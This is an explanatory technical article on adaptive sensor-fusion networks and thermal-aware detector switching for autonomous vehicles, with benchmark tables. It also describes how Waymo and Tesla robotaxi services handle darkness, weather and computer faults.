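SWAN's controller also begins by condensing each sensor's data into a short list of numbers, called a quality embedding. It is trained to classify the type of damage, such as darkness or camera fog, whereas ADMN's controller was trained to predict how much noise the researchers had added.

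The controller receives the quality embedding together with a budget embedding, which ADMN lacks and which specifies how many layers the controller may use. Each permitted budget has its own fixed pattern of sine-wave values. Training uses a random budget for each input, so a single controller learns to handle all of them and can switch budgets from one frame to the next.

SWAN also changes how the controller learns to select layers. It replaces ADMN's shortcut with NeuralSort, a smooth approximation of sorting from Grover, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic Optimization of Sorting Networks via Continuous Relaxations*. For *n* scores *s*, NeuralSort builds a table whose row *i* gives each layer's share of the *i*-th place:

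$$\hat P_i = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{(n+1-2i)\,s - d}{\tau}\right)$$

Here *d* lists each score's total distance from all the others. Softmax converts a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The temperature τ sets how blurred the ranking is.

Take three layers, A, B and C, with scores of 3, 1 and 2, and a budget of two. Score A is 2 away from B and 1 away from C, so its entry in *d* is 3. The entries for B and C are 3 and 2. For first place the multiplier (*n* + 1 − 2*i*) is 2, which gives 2*s* − *d* = (3, −1, 2). For second place it is 0, which leaves −*d* = (−3, −3, −2). With τ at 0.5, softmax gives these shares:

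| | A (score 3) | B (score 1) | C (score 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Second place | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| Sum of both rows | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.91 |

The bottom row adds up to the budget of two, apart from rounding. SWAN uses these sums as gates during training. A layer with gate *g* outputs

$$h_{\text{new}} = g\,f(h) + (1-g)\,h$$

where *h* is its input and *f*(*h*) its normal output. Layer A therefore has almost its full effect and layer B very little. A small rise in B's score would open its gate slightly, so training can measure whether using B more would improve detection.

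During SWAN's training, τ starts at 0.5 and falls with every pass through the data. By the tenth pass it is 0.05, and the three gates are practically 1, 0 and 1. Training therefore ends under nearly the same conditions as on the road, where the controller runs the layers with the highest scores. Grover and colleagues proved that every row of the table has its peak at a different item, so the peaks of the first *k* rows identify exactly *k* items. *PiRank* (2020), a study of ranking methods, also uses this property.

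Wu and colleagues compared the two controllers' layer scores when the LiDAR data was blurred and the budget was six layers. ADMN's choices were close to arbitrary: it picked one camera layer with a score of 0.65 and rejected another with 0.62. SWAN chose four LiDAR layers with scores near 3, while the rejected LiDAR layers all scored below −1.8. Its last choice was less clear-cut, as it picked a camera layer at −1.69 over a LiDAR layer at −1.89. SWAN also no longer has to run the first layer of each backbone, which matters when the budget is only four layers.

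### Using less than the budget

ADMN always uses its whole computing budget, even on an empty road. SWAN adds SkipGate, a small network that decides whether to run each layer the controller has selected. Its inputs include the average of the features so far, the quality embedding, the layer's position, the number of selected layers remaining and the number of layers assigned to the other sensor. During training, a penalty for every layer used trains SkipGate to skip layers that contribute little.

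In one example with blurred LiDAR data and a budget of 16 layers, SkipGate ran 15 in an ordinary street scene. In a scene with few objects it ran 5, only one of them for the cameras. SkipGate judges a scene by features from the layers that have already run, but a faint pedestrian on an otherwise empty road may become recognisable only in later layers. It could therefore skip the layers needed to detect the pedestrian, and average scores would not show this risk.

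The last addition, token pruning, takes place between the backbones and the detection head. Without it, the head may receive more than 30,000 tokens, many of them describing sky or background trees. Another small network selects the tokens worth keeping, and the head processes only those. On average, the network kept 26% of the camera tokens and 49% of the LiDAR tokens. When fog degraded the camera image, it discarded most of the camera tokens, and the few it kept were around vehicles.

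### Accuracy under five kinds of damage

Wu and colleagues used MultiCorrupt's software to damage clear, dry nuScenes scenes in five ways. The controller had trained on the same five, so these tests do not show how it handles unfamiliar damage. With the controller alone, before SkipGate or pruning, SWAN's mAP was:

| Layer budget | Fewer LiDAR beams | LiDAR motion blur | Camera fog | Camera motion blur | Darkness |
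|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 27.7 | 57.3 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 60.5 |
| 8 | 26.1 | 49.2 | 56.7 | 56.8 | 57.8 |
| 6 | 22.6 | 45.2 | 54.7 | 56.0 | 55.8 |
| 4 | 16.1 | 42.0 | 55.8 | 56.5 | 56.1 |

Cutting the budget from 16 layers to 4 lowers the score by only 4 to 5 points when the cameras are damaged, because a few LiDAR layers provide most of the performance. The drop is 12 to 15 points when the LiDAR is damaged.

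Choosing layers well also helped most when the LiDAR had fewer beams. With a budget of four layers, an equal split of two per sensor scored 3.88 mAP, while SWAN's controller scored 16.12.

When the LiDAR data was blurred and the budget was small, the controller still gave most of the layers to the LiDAR, and an equal split did worse. Blurred LiDAR data was evidently still more useful to this network than clean images.

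In all three camera conditions, the controller scored slightly lower with six layers than with four. It has to use its whole budget, and the two extra layers seem to have done some harm. In camera fog, SkipGate raised the six-layer score from 54.7 to 55.8, the same as with four layers. But with LiDAR motion blur, where the extra layers had helped, it lowered the six-layer score from 45.2 to 42.0, also the same as with four.

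SWAN also did not always beat ADMN. The NDS scores with camera motion blur were:

| Layer budget | Equal split | ADMN | SWAN, controller only | Full SWAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 67.2 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 64.4 | 65.7 | 64.8 | 64.2 |
| 6 | 61.7 | 62.9 | 64.6 | 64.4 |
| 4 | 57.7 | 60.6 | 64.8 | 65.0 |

With 8 layers, ADMN outperforms both versions of SWAN, and with 16 it leads full SWAN by more than 2 points. SWAN is clearly better with 4 and 6 layers. Full SWAN scores the same with 4 layers as with 16, so the larger budget did not improve its accuracy in this condition by this measure.

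Fixed detectors that use one sensor also did better than SWAN in some of these tests. SST, which uses only LiDAR, is unaffected by camera blur and scored 66.4 NDS, more than either version of SWAN with eight layers or fewer. PETR, which uses only cameras, is unaffected by missing LiDAR beams and scored 32.6 mAP, twice what SWAN's controller scored with four layers and more than it scored with 16. Each of these detectors fails when its own sensor does, and PETR needs far more arithmetic than SWAN. Even so, an adaptive network is not necessarily the best use of limited computing once one sensor is known to be bad. Wu and colleagues did not compare SWAN with small fusion networks trained from scratch for each budget, which sometimes outperformed ADMN.

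### Real rain and darkness

Wu and colleagues then tested SWAN on the real rainy and dark scenes in nuScenes, which they had left out of the synthetic tests. SWAN's added parts had been trained on artificial darkness but not on any rain. When the computing budget was small, SWAN still performed better than an equal split between the sensors.

SkipGate lost accuracy with large budgets because it skipped far too many layers. The artificial damage in its training was severe, so it probably learned to usually skip a damaged sensor's layers. Real night and rain images in nuScenes often contain more usable detail than the training images did, and SkipGate discarded that detail. The network's output would not have revealed the mistake, since the network had stayed within its budget and finished early.

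The researchers retrained SkipGate and the token pruning on real rainy and dark scenes from the nuScenes training set. The network then ran more layers and recovered the lost accuracy. Such retraining requires recordings of the conditions the vehicle will meet. The retraining and test scenes also came from the same dataset, with the same sensors and cities, so the recovery might be smaller elsewhere.

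### Why fewer layers save little time

SWAN reduces arithmetic much more than it reduces latency. On an RTX 4090 desktop card, Wu and colleagues measured:

| Version | GFLOPs | Latency |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 layers | 651 | 125 ms |
| 16 layers, equal split | 556 | 121 ms |
| 16 layers, controller and SkipGate | 456 | 116 ms |
| 16 layers, full SWAN | 428 | 83 ms |
| 4 layers, equal split | 362 | 99 ms |
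| 4 layers, controller and SkipGate | 359 | 104 ms |
| 4 layers, full SWAN | 331 | 72 ms |

Removing 16 of the 20 layers cuts the arithmetic by 45% but the latency by only 17%, from 125 to 104 milliseconds. The controller takes 1.5 milliseconds, and each SkipGate decision adds 0.2 or 0.3. The researchers attribute much of the remaining overhead to PyTorch, which must pass data between the CPU and GPU for every decision. They suggest compiling the network with TensorRT to reduce this overhead.

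The equal-split results suggest that the layers the controller can switch off account for only about a quarter of the running time. Going from 20 layers to 16 removes four camera layers and saves 3.9 milliseconds, or about 1 millisecond per layer. Going from 16 to 4 removes six layers of each kind and saves 22 milliseconds. If the camera layers again take about 1 millisecond each, each LiDAR layer takes about 2.7. By this estimate, all 20 layers take 33 of the 125 milliseconds. The rest goes to parts the controller cannot switch off, such as the detection head and the convolutional layers that process the LiDAR features.

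Token pruning works so much better because it speeds up the detection head. It saves about 32 milliseconds whether the budget is 4 layers or 16, roughly as much as removing every adjustable layer would. Most of full SWAN's speed gain therefore comes from pruning, which does not depend on the layer budget. Pruning also brings the latency under the 90-millisecond deadline from the earlier example of a car at 40 kilometres per hour, but leaves at most 18 milliseconds for everything else.

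Skipping layers saves more on slower hardware, where the calculations themselves take longer and PyTorch's overhead is a smaller share of the total. On a Jetson Orin board, with fog added to the camera images, the controller and SkipGate reduced latency compared with an equal split:

| Power setting | Reduction in latency |
|---|---|
| No cap | 7.4% |
| 50 watts | 9.9% |
| 30 watts | 16.5% |

Adding token pruning brought the reduction to more than 50%, but the board is still slow. Wu and colleagues report that SkipGate saved more than 100 milliseconds. Since that saving was never more than 16.5%, the equal-split network must have needed over 600 milliseconds per frame in at least one power setting. Halving that would leave about 300 milliseconds, in which a car at 40 kilometres per hour travels 3.3 metres.

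### A layer budget is not a time limit

Wu and colleagues name thermal throttling as one of the changes SWAN is meant to handle, but their April paper contains no test in which a chip heated up. The Jetson's power settings do slow the processor, but the researchers kept each one fixed while timing the network. SWAN also does not work out its own budget, so a person or another program has to notice that the chip is slowing down and tell the controller to use fewer layers.

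Even a well-chosen layer budget would not guarantee an on-time result, because SWAN counts a camera layer and a LiDAR layer as one each. By the estimate above, eight camera layers would take about 8 milliseconds on the desktop card and eight LiDAR layers about 22. If the cameras went dark and the controller moved their layers to the LiDAR, the network would stay within its budget but finish later.

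The amount of time SWAN can recover is also small. Suppose heat lowers the clock speed by 25%, so every step takes a third longer. The 20-layer network slows from 125 to 166 milliseconds. Cutting it to four layers with the controller and SkipGate reduces that to 139 milliseconds, which is still slower than the full network on a cool chip. For full SWAN, going from 16 layers to 4 reduces latency by 13%, which could offset a clock speed loss of about 13%, but hardware throttling on Jetson boards cuts the clock speed by at least 50%.

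A designer could set the budget in units closer to time. ADMN tried this with a network for sound and video, setting the budget in audio layers and counting each video layer as three because it needed three times as much arithmetic. Arithmetic would be a misleading unit for driving, because SWAN's camera layers need about 2.4 times as many operations as its LiDAR layers but take only about a third as long.

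Other networks take a time limit directly. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Inference Adaptively for Multimodal Large Language Models*, built one for a model that answers questions about images. Wu (2026), in the dissertation *Adapting Multimodal Systems to Inference Time Variations*, expressed SWAN's budget as the total running time of its backbones. He also worked on inferring the budget from the state of the computer, and ran the controller alongside a background program with a changing load.

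These additions address two weaknesses of the April design: its budget comes from an outside source, and its layers are unequal. A limit on backbone time still leaves out the detection head and the other fixed parts, which account for most of SWAN's latency on the desktop card. The limit would also have to account for the current clock speed, since layer times measured on a cool chip would be too short for a hot one. Running a background program tests adaptation to contention, which can start and stop within a frame, whereas heat builds up over minutes and persists after the load falls.

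## Switching detectors before the chip overheats

SWAN adapts by skipping layers within one network. A vehicle can also adapt by choosing among several complete detectors for each frame, or by ignoring one of its sensors. Complete detectors can differ far more in speed than SWAN's settings do. On an Apple M5 laptop, Roy and colleagues measured 189 milliseconds per frame for the largest of four YOLO11 configurations and 7 for the smallest.

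### Choosing a detector for the conditions

A smaller detector can be the safer choice in bad conditions. *Context and Noise Aware Resilience for Autonomous Driving Applications* (Alikhani, Kanduri and colleagues, 2024) compared several 2D detectors on nuScenes scenes with and without added noise. The largest, a version of Faster R-CNN, did best on clean images, but a smaller version that takes half the time beat it on noisy images in every setting the paper plotted.

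The method then used the most accurate detector for each combination of driving scene and noise. This was 1.83 times as fast as always using the detector that is best on clean images. The abstract gives that figure as an average, but the main text gives it as a maximum. Average prediction confidence did not fall, but that average excludes missed objects. The method relied on knowing in advance how each detector performs in each condition.

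The selector in *Enhancing Vision-Based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Reda, El sheimy and Moussa, 2026) chooses between YOLO11 and RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, using the image's brightness, blur, entropy and edge density. On artificially degraded KITTI images, it scored 0.5 to 4.2 mAP higher than the better detector in each pair. But the strongest RT-DETR was always paired with a YOLO11 that had never trained on KITTI, so the test does not show how much selection would add to two well-trained detectors.

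### The cost of a switch

A switch is quick only if the other detector is already in memory. Hu, Qian and colleagues (2024) found in *t-READi* that loading a 200-megabyte model took about 160 milliseconds, long enough for a car at 40 kilometres per hour to travel 1.8 metres. Keeping every model loaded avoids the delay but takes memory from other programs.

t-READi instead keeps one network, such as BEVFusion, and swaps small sets of weights tuned for fog, snow, blur or poor exposure. A swap usually takes less than 10 milliseconds, and the extra weights need about 5% more memory at most. The paper advertises an almost 15-fold cut in "inference latency", but that figure matches the switching time. Processing each frame takes about 3% longer than before.

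On recordings of real dense fog, the swapped weights raised PV-RCNN's average precision on cars from 40.9 to 47.4, almost matching the 47.6 from retraining the whole network. Hu and colleagues also trained their fusion network to cope with missing sensors. Its mAP fell from 71 to 59 as they removed cameras, compared with a fall from 72 to 52 when they simply filled the missing images with zeros. They ran the system on a server with a desktop graphics card and left choosing weights automatically from LiDAR data to future work.

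### Why slow frames warn too late

These systems switch when the sensor data changes. Thermal-Headroom Routing, which Roy and colleagues released in October 2026, switches to keep the chip from throttling. It chooses among the same four configurations as their earlier router, which ignored heat. The configurations range from C1, the largest, to C4, the smallest.

A router that monitors only latency can't react until frames slow down, and by then the chip is hot and will stay slow until it cools. The simulated chip in the October study has the same thermal values as the worked example in the section on heat and draws 25 watts when it runs C1 nonstop. It throttles at 90 °C, cutting its power by 40%, and returns to full speed at 85 °C.

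In 45 °C air, the chip again takes about a minute to reach 90 °C. Frames run at normal speed throughout that minute, so latency can't be used to predict the slowdown. If C1 keeps running, the throttled chip draws 15 watts and takes 12 seconds to cool to 85 °C. In the simulation, the always-large policy went as long as 12.5 seconds without an on-time detection, during which a car at 40 kilometres per hour would travel 139 metres.

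In 55 °C air, the gap lasted 91 seconds, until the end of the two-minute run. At 15 watts, the chip cools toward 85 °C, the temperature at which throttling is set to end, but never quite reaches it. The 91-second result therefore depends heavily on the chosen settings. If throttling ended at 86 °C instead, the gap would last about 48 seconds in the thermal model.

A latency-only router avoids such long gaps because it moves to a smaller configuration after a slow frame. Its longest streak of late frames averaged 0.9 seconds at both temperatures. But the chip was already throttling by the time the router reacted, and it throttled for 12% of the run at 45 °C and 36% at 55 °C.

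### Forecasting the temperature

Thermal-Headroom Routing predicts how hot the chip would be after running each configuration *c* for the next *H* frames:

$$\hat T_H(c) = T_\infty(c) + \big(\hat T - T_\infty(c)\big)\left(1-\frac{\Delta t}{\tau}\right)^{H}$$

Here *T̂* is the current temperature reading, Δ*t* the time between frames and τ the time constant. *T*<sub>∞</sub>(*c*) is the temperature the chip would settle at if it ran *c* indefinitely.

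The router forecasts the chip's temperature 50 frames ahead, or 5 seconds at 10 frames a second. With a time constant of 30 seconds, the last factor is (1 − 0.1/30)<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.846, so the chip's temperature moves about 15% of the way to its settling point in those 5 seconds. The router excludes any configuration forecast to reach 88 °C, 2 °C below the throttling point, except C4, which is always available. From the remaining configurations that should meet the deadline, it picks the one with the highest expected accuracy.

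In 45 °C air, C1 would settle at 95 °C. The router therefore bars it when

$$95 - 0.846\,(95-\hat T) \ge 88$$

which happens once the chip reads about 86.7 °C. In hotter air the chip heats faster, so the limit has to be lower:

| Air | C1 would settle at | Router bars C1 from |
|---|---|---|
| 35 °C | 85 °C | Never |
| 40 °C | 90 °C | 87.6 °C |
| 45 °C | 95 °C | 86.7 °C |
| 50 °C | 100 °C | 85.8 °C |
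| 55 °C | 105 °C | 84.9 °C |

For C1, the forecast amounts to a thermostat whose threshold falls by about 0.9 °C for every 5 °C rise in air temperature. It requires a measurement of the air temperature around the computer, as well as the chip's thermal resistance and time constant. The whole routing decision takes about 7 microseconds per frame.

When the router bars C1, it can fall back on C2, which finishes sooner and lets the chip idle for the rest of the frame. At 45 °C it alternated between the two and held the chip just below 85 °C in one plotted run. (Sensor noise of 1 °C and a rule against rapid switching keep the real pattern from following the table exactly.)

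### Two minutes in hot air

Roy and colleagues tested the router on seven real camera recordings: a clean off-road drive, rough terrain, rain, snow, fog, night, and a dirty fisheye lens. They repeated each recording to reach 1,200 router decisions, simulated eight air temperatures from 20 to 55 °C, and ran every case with 20 sets of random latencies and sensor errors. They fixed the router's settings before the first test run.

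The deadline was C1's median latency on a cool chip, between 211 and 341 milliseconds depending on the recording. C1 therefore misses about half its deadlines even in cool air, while the other three configurations always meet theirs on a cool chip. "Agreement" in the table is how well a policy's detections match C1's on the same frames, so C1 scores 1 by definition. The thermostat is the latency-only router plus one rule that bars C1 whenever the measured chip temperature is 88 °C or higher.

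| Policy | Missed, 45 °C | Throttled, 45 °C | Agreement, 45 °C | Missed, 55 °C | Throttled, 55 °C | Agreement, 55 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always large (C1) | 60.3% | 20.3% | 1.000 | 87.7% | 75.5% | 1.000 |
| Always small (C4) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.695 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.695 |
| Latency only | 44.3% | 12.2% | 0.975 | 32.3% | 36.3% | 0.929 |
| Thermostat | 41.2% | 0.0% | 0.958 | 29.0% | 0.0% | 0.899 |
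| Forecast | 39.6% | 0.0% | 0.950 | 25.1% | 0.0% | 0.883 |

With the forecasting router, the chip never throttled in these runs. Compared with the latency-only router, its deadline-miss rate was 4.7 percentage points lower at 45 °C and 7.2 points lower at 55 °C, and it used 12% to 13% less energy per on-time result. The tradeoff was lower agreement. At 35 °C and below, the chip never reached 90 °C and all three routers made identical choices.

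All three routers missed fewer deadlines in the hotter air because the heat made them use C1 less often, and C1 is late half the time at any temperature. Much of the forecast's advantage also comes from using C1 less often.

The study also combines timing and accuracy in one score, which counts a result's agreement if it arrives on time and zero if it is late. The forecasting router scored 0.554 at 45 °C and 0.632 at 55 °C, compared with 0.532 and 0.607 for the latency-only router. With a deadline this tight, always using the small detector beats all three routers. It scores 0.695, the same as its agreement, because it is never late.

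Agreement with C1 is also a doubtful measure of accuracy, because the four configurations differed little when Roy and colleagues earlier checked them against real labels in rain. If the differences were as small in other conditions, a vehicle would gain little by running C1 and could avoid the heat by always using C4.

### Simpler rules that do as well

Roy and colleagues tested whether the forecast helps by timing C1 well or only by running it less often. They built a control that ran C1 on the same share of frames without reading the temperature. It missed as many deadlines as the forecasting router on all seven recordings at 45 °C and on six of the seven at 55 °C. On a known chip in steady air, the number of missed deadlines depended almost entirely on the share of frames given to C1.

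A well-chosen thermostat did just as well as the forecasting router. In 45 °C air, the router's results fell between those of thermostats set to 86 and 87 °C. In 55 °C air, they matched those of a thermostat set to 85 °C. The formula predicts this, because it bars C1 at 86.7 °C in 45 °C air and at 84.9 °C in 55 °C air.

The forecast becomes useful when the air temperature changes. A duty cap is a fixed limit on the share of frames that C1 may process. The researchers set one to match the forecasting router at 45 °C and then tested both in other air:

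| Air | Throttled, cap | Missed, cap | Agreement, cap | Missed, forecast | Agreement, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 °C | 0.0% | 39.5% | 0.946 | 49.9% | 1.000 |
| 45 °C | 0.0% | 39.5% | 0.946 | 39.6% | 0.950 |
| 50 °C | 15.6% | 36.9% | 0.930 | 32.3% | 0.914 |
| 55 °C | 31.0% | 31.2% | 0.902 | 25.1% | 0.883 |

The cap restricted C1 unnecessarily in cooler air and failed to prevent throttling in hotter air. A cap set for 55 °C prevented most of the throttling at that temperature but reduced agreement by 12 points at 35 °C.

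Chips also differ in thermal resistance. On a simulated chip with 20% higher resistance in 55 °C air, the 88 °C thermostat throttled for up to 29% of the run, while the forecasting router never did. The comparison favours the router, because the researchers gave it the new chip's resistance but did not adjust the thermostat. By the formula, a thermostat set to about 83 °C would have barred C1 at the same point as the router, but they did not test one. In another test, at 45 °C, they gave the router a value for thermal resistance that was 30% too low or too high. It still never throttled, but it used C1 too often or too rarely.

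### When the detector has time to spare

The ranking changes when the deadline is 25% longer. C1 then finishes on time whenever the chip is cool, so only throttling makes it late:

| | Missed, 45 °C | Combined score, 45 °C | Missed, 55 °C | Combined score, 55 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latency only | 0.5% | 0.970 | 1.0% | 0.919 |
| Thermostat | 0.0% | 0.958 | 0.0% | 0.899 |
| Forecast | 0.0% | 0.950 | 0.0% | 0.883 |

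With the latency-only router, the chip still throttled as often as before, for 12% and 36% of the run at the two temperatures. This did little harm, because C2, C3 and C4 finish on time even on a throttled chip and the router switches to them after one slow frame. The latency-only router had a better combined score than the forecasting router on six of the seven recordings at each temperature. The forecasting router lost more accuracy by holding C1 back than it would have lost to throttling.

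These scores measure only the detector's results. Throttling slows every program on the chip, so if the car's planner shares the processor, preventing throttling may be worthwhile even when the detector would still finish on time.

### Heating and throttling on real chips

No chip throttled in the October study. For throttled frames, the simulation used latencies recorded while another program competed for the processor. The 95th percentile of those latencies is about 2.5 times the normal one. Real throttling can start at a higher temperature than in the simulation and slow the chip far less at first, as it did near 99 °C when Lu and colleagues heated a Jetson AGX Orin. In the simulation, C1 settles at 50 °C above the air temperature, so it would reach 99 °C only in air hotter than 49 °C.

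The simulation also made a decision every tenth of a second, although C1 takes two to three times that long to run. When the researchers gave each decision a full deadline period, the forecast's lead over the latency-only router grew to between 6.2 and 9.5 points in air of 45 to 55 °C. The control that ran C1 equally often still matched the forecast.

To check the heating model, they ran C1 nonstop for seven minutes on the M5 laptop. The simple one-temperature model matched the measured temperatures to within 1 °C. The time constant was 20 seconds, and the graphics processor warmed by 41 °C, close to the 40 °C assumed in the simulation. The thermal resistance was 2.8 °C per watt, higher than on any chip they simulated, but the laptop drew less power. It reached 95.6 °C and never throttled, with a median latency of 187 milliseconds in the first half-minute and 186 in the last. With C4, the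 time constant was 45 seconds, probably because the fans ran more slowly, so a single pair of values does not describe even this one computer.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Performance-Resource Dilemma*, switched detectors by temperature on a real board, a Jetson Orin NX. Their controller picks one of three sizes of YOLOv8 based on the graphics processor's temperature and load and the number of objects in view. They report that it slowed the rise in temperature over a 363-frame video. On drone footage, however, it found 37.8% of the objects, while the middle-sized detector running all the time found 41.9%, with fewer false detections for each correct one.

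Slowing the clock is another way to prevent throttling, and it leaves the detections unchanged. In *Sustainable Edge Vision via Empirically Calibrated DVFS*, Marasini and Zhou (2026) ran YOLOv8n for 30 minutes at a time on a Raspberry Pi 5 in a room at about 23 °C. Their scheduler lowers the clock at 75 °C and again at 79 °C, and waits at least 20 seconds between changes.

| Clock setting | Frames per second | Throttling events | Settling temperature | Energy per frame |
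|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed, no fan | 12.3 | 1,823 | 84.8 °C | 0.586 J |
| Fixed at 75% speed, no fan | 12.1 | 0 | 80.3 °C | 0.524 J |
| Scheduler, no fan | 11.8 | 0 | 73.7 °C | 0.531 J |
| Full speed, fan | 14.5 | 0 | 63.4 °C | 0.563 J |

Without a fan, the setting that throttled 1,823 times still processed more frames than any other, and throttling here mainly wasted energy. A fixed lower clock beat the scheduler on both speed and energy, though it ran closer to the temperature limit. The scheduler's trigger for rapid heating never fired. In exploratory tests with air at 27 °C or above, the scheduler could no longer control the temperature.

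In Lu and colleagues' tests of a language model on real hardware, forecasting helped meet latency targets but did not prevent throttling. In 65 °C air, their controller first throttled after 30 seconds, compared with 63 for the board's default software. However, 5.7% of requests missed their latency targets with their controller, compared with 31.4% with the default and 12.3% with the best alternative. Its temperature forecasts were wrong by 1.94 °C on average, which would use up almost all of the 2 °C margin in Thermal-Headroom Routing.

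## How vehicles in service handle darkness, weather and computer faults

Companies that run driverless cars decide in advance where, when and in what weather the cars may drive, which engineers call the operational design domain. If a car's perception network detects poorly in fog, for example, the company can prevent harm by keeping the car parked until the fog lifts. Within the permitted conditions, a car can still slow down, clean its sensors, switch to a backup computer or stop, all without changing the perception network.

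### Limits on roads, weather and speed

Regulators impose some limits. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the state barred Waymo's robotaxis from its freeways starting 11 November 2026, after incidents that included three of them driving into a construction closure. Weather limits also keep cars out of conditions they handle badly, though weather played no part in this ban.

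Waymo set weather limits of its own twice that month. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company suspended service in the city on 18 November after flooded streets stopped several cars and caused traffic jams. Five days later, it paused service before the next storm arrived. *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (KJLH, 2026) gives the company's reasons as the rain forecast, exceptionally high tides and public safety advisories, not blocked sensors. A camera or LiDAR with a clear view of a flooded street may still be unable to measure the water's depth.

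A car that keeps driving in poor visibility can slow down until it is able to stop within the distance at which it detects obstacles. The table gives the highest speeds that allow this for the LiDAR ranges calculated earlier for fog, with a reaction time of half a second and firm braking at 4 metres per second squared:

| Visibility | Top speed, surface reflecting 10% of the light | Top speed, surface a tenth as reflective |
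|---|---|---|
| Clear | 137 km/h | 74 km/h |
| 300 m | 87 km/h | 59 km/h |
| 100 m | 64 km/h | 47 km/h |
| 50 m | 50 km/h | 39 km/h |

On ice, the same car might brake at only 1 metre per second squared. In 100-metre visibility, it would then have to stay at or below 25 km/h to stop for the darker surface.

### From fog to a safe stop

Take a driverless car that enters fog with 50-metre visibility at 60 km/h. Designs differ between companies, but the response might go like this.

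The car's monitors must first detect the change. If that takes 0.6 seconds, the longest delay in Roy and colleagues' tests of camera faults, the car travels 10 metres in that time. Fog or a dirty sensor window could cause the sparse point cloud, so the car washes and heats its sensor windows. The point cloud stays sparse, which suggests fog.

Meanwhile the car slows to 39 km/h. Braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it takes 2.9 seconds to do this and travels another 40 metres. The car is therefore going too fast to stop for a dark obstacle during its first 50 metres in the fog.

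If the fog then thickens beyond the car's operating limits, the planner searches for a place away from traffic, and the car switches on its hazard lights and pulls in. Braking gently from 39 km/h takes 29 metres. Engineers call this a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state in which a crash is least likely. The operator's staff can send the car on when the fog lifts, or collect it.

The car has fewer options when its main computer fails. Waymo's safety reports describe a second computer that runs in the background and can stop the car. In one possible arrangement, the main computer regularly sends the backup a short emergency path to follow. Braking from 60 km/h at a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared takes 4.2 seconds and 35 metres, so the path must be at least that long. The backup will not react to a pedestrian who steps onto the path after the failure unless it can read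 some of the sensors itself.

Stopping in a traffic lane is also risky. In 50-metre visibility, the driver in the earlier example would hit a stationary car, because they need 57 metres to stop from 80 km/h. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons, so the public record does not show whether visibility or a computer fault contributed.

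Software in an ordinary car can also hand control to the driver. That isn't possible in Tesla's Cybercab, which entered commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 without a conventional steering wheel or pedals, according to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

### Waymo's three kinds of sensor and its winter programme

Potter reports in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* that Waymo's newest system has 13 cameras, four LiDARs and six radars. Waymo says in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) that it combines them because their views complement one another, especially in bad weather. Dmitri Dolgov, who leads Waymo's engineering, argues that camera-only systems stop getting safer too early, however much data they train on.

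The measurements in earlier sections support the first argument, within limits. LiDAR makes up for cameras' weakness in the dark, but thick fog and heavy snow impair both, leaving only radar, which gives a coarse picture. Dolgov's argument is harder to check because it concerns how safety improves with experience, and neither company has published a comparison that isolates the effect of the sensors.

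Waymo also tries to keep its sensors clean. An automatic system with heating elements clears the sensor windows so that a car can keep carrying passengers without pulling over. Cleaning removes mud, ice and water drops, but not fog or snow in the air.

To prepare for snow, Waymo first drove tens of thousands of miles in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. Its software learns to distinguish snow, slush, ice and normal road. When a car detects poor grip, it slows down, changes how it accelerates and brakes, and shares its measurements with other Waymo cars in the city. The company practises loss of grip on closed courses and simulates rare events, such as heavy snow in New Orleans.

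Waymo now offers public rides in at least one city with regular snow. It began opening driverless rides in Denver in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and started testing without a human driver in Detroit in October (Kast and Grainer, 2026, *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*).

Waymo's Denver service is open, but the cars may not run in every snowfall. In its winter post, Waymo promises "clear guidelines about when our vehicles will operate based on local conditions", but gives no limit for snowfall or visibility. The first winter with public passengers in Denver has just begun, so it is too early to know how often snow will stop the service.

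### Tesla's cameras and the closing time in Austin

Tesla relies on cameras alone. WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) describes this as a bet on lower costs, which would make large fleets affordable. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called LiDAR "a fool's errand" in 2019. Price has since become a weaker argument against LiDAR. Potter notes that the car maker Rivian puts the sensor's cost at a few hundred dollars per vehicle.

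Tesla's Austin service accepted rides from 6 a.m. to midnight when it opened in June 2025. Tesla later moved closing time to 10 p.m. in all its markets, and on 3 October 2026 Musk announced an extension to 11 p.m. in Austin. He said the remaining limit was meant to avoid running over pets that are hard to see at night, "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark".

That is a problem of low contrast, like the pedestrian's coat that is lost in pixel noise at night. The closing time reduces the problem, but the cars still drive for hours after dark, because the sun sets in Austin at about 7:15 p.m. in early October and 5:30 p.m. in December.

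Musk also says that cameras can see very well in the dark when the AI works from a "photon count". Software that reads the sensor's raw values may well keep faint detail that ordinary image processing throws away, but it cannot remove photon noise. Musk's stated reason for Tesla's 11 p.m. limit also implies that the cameras do not yet see well enough in the dark.

Tesla's robotaxis were on Detroit's streets by November 2026, according to WJR, so both approaches will face a Michigan winter. Any comparison will be rough, since the two fleets may differ in size, routes and the weather in which their operators suspend service.

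### The federal investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

NHTSA's main investigation of poor visibility concerns Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. The driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. The agency opened the case in October 2024 after four crashes. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) listed nine crashes, one of them fatal, when the agency closed the preliminary stage on 18 March 2026.

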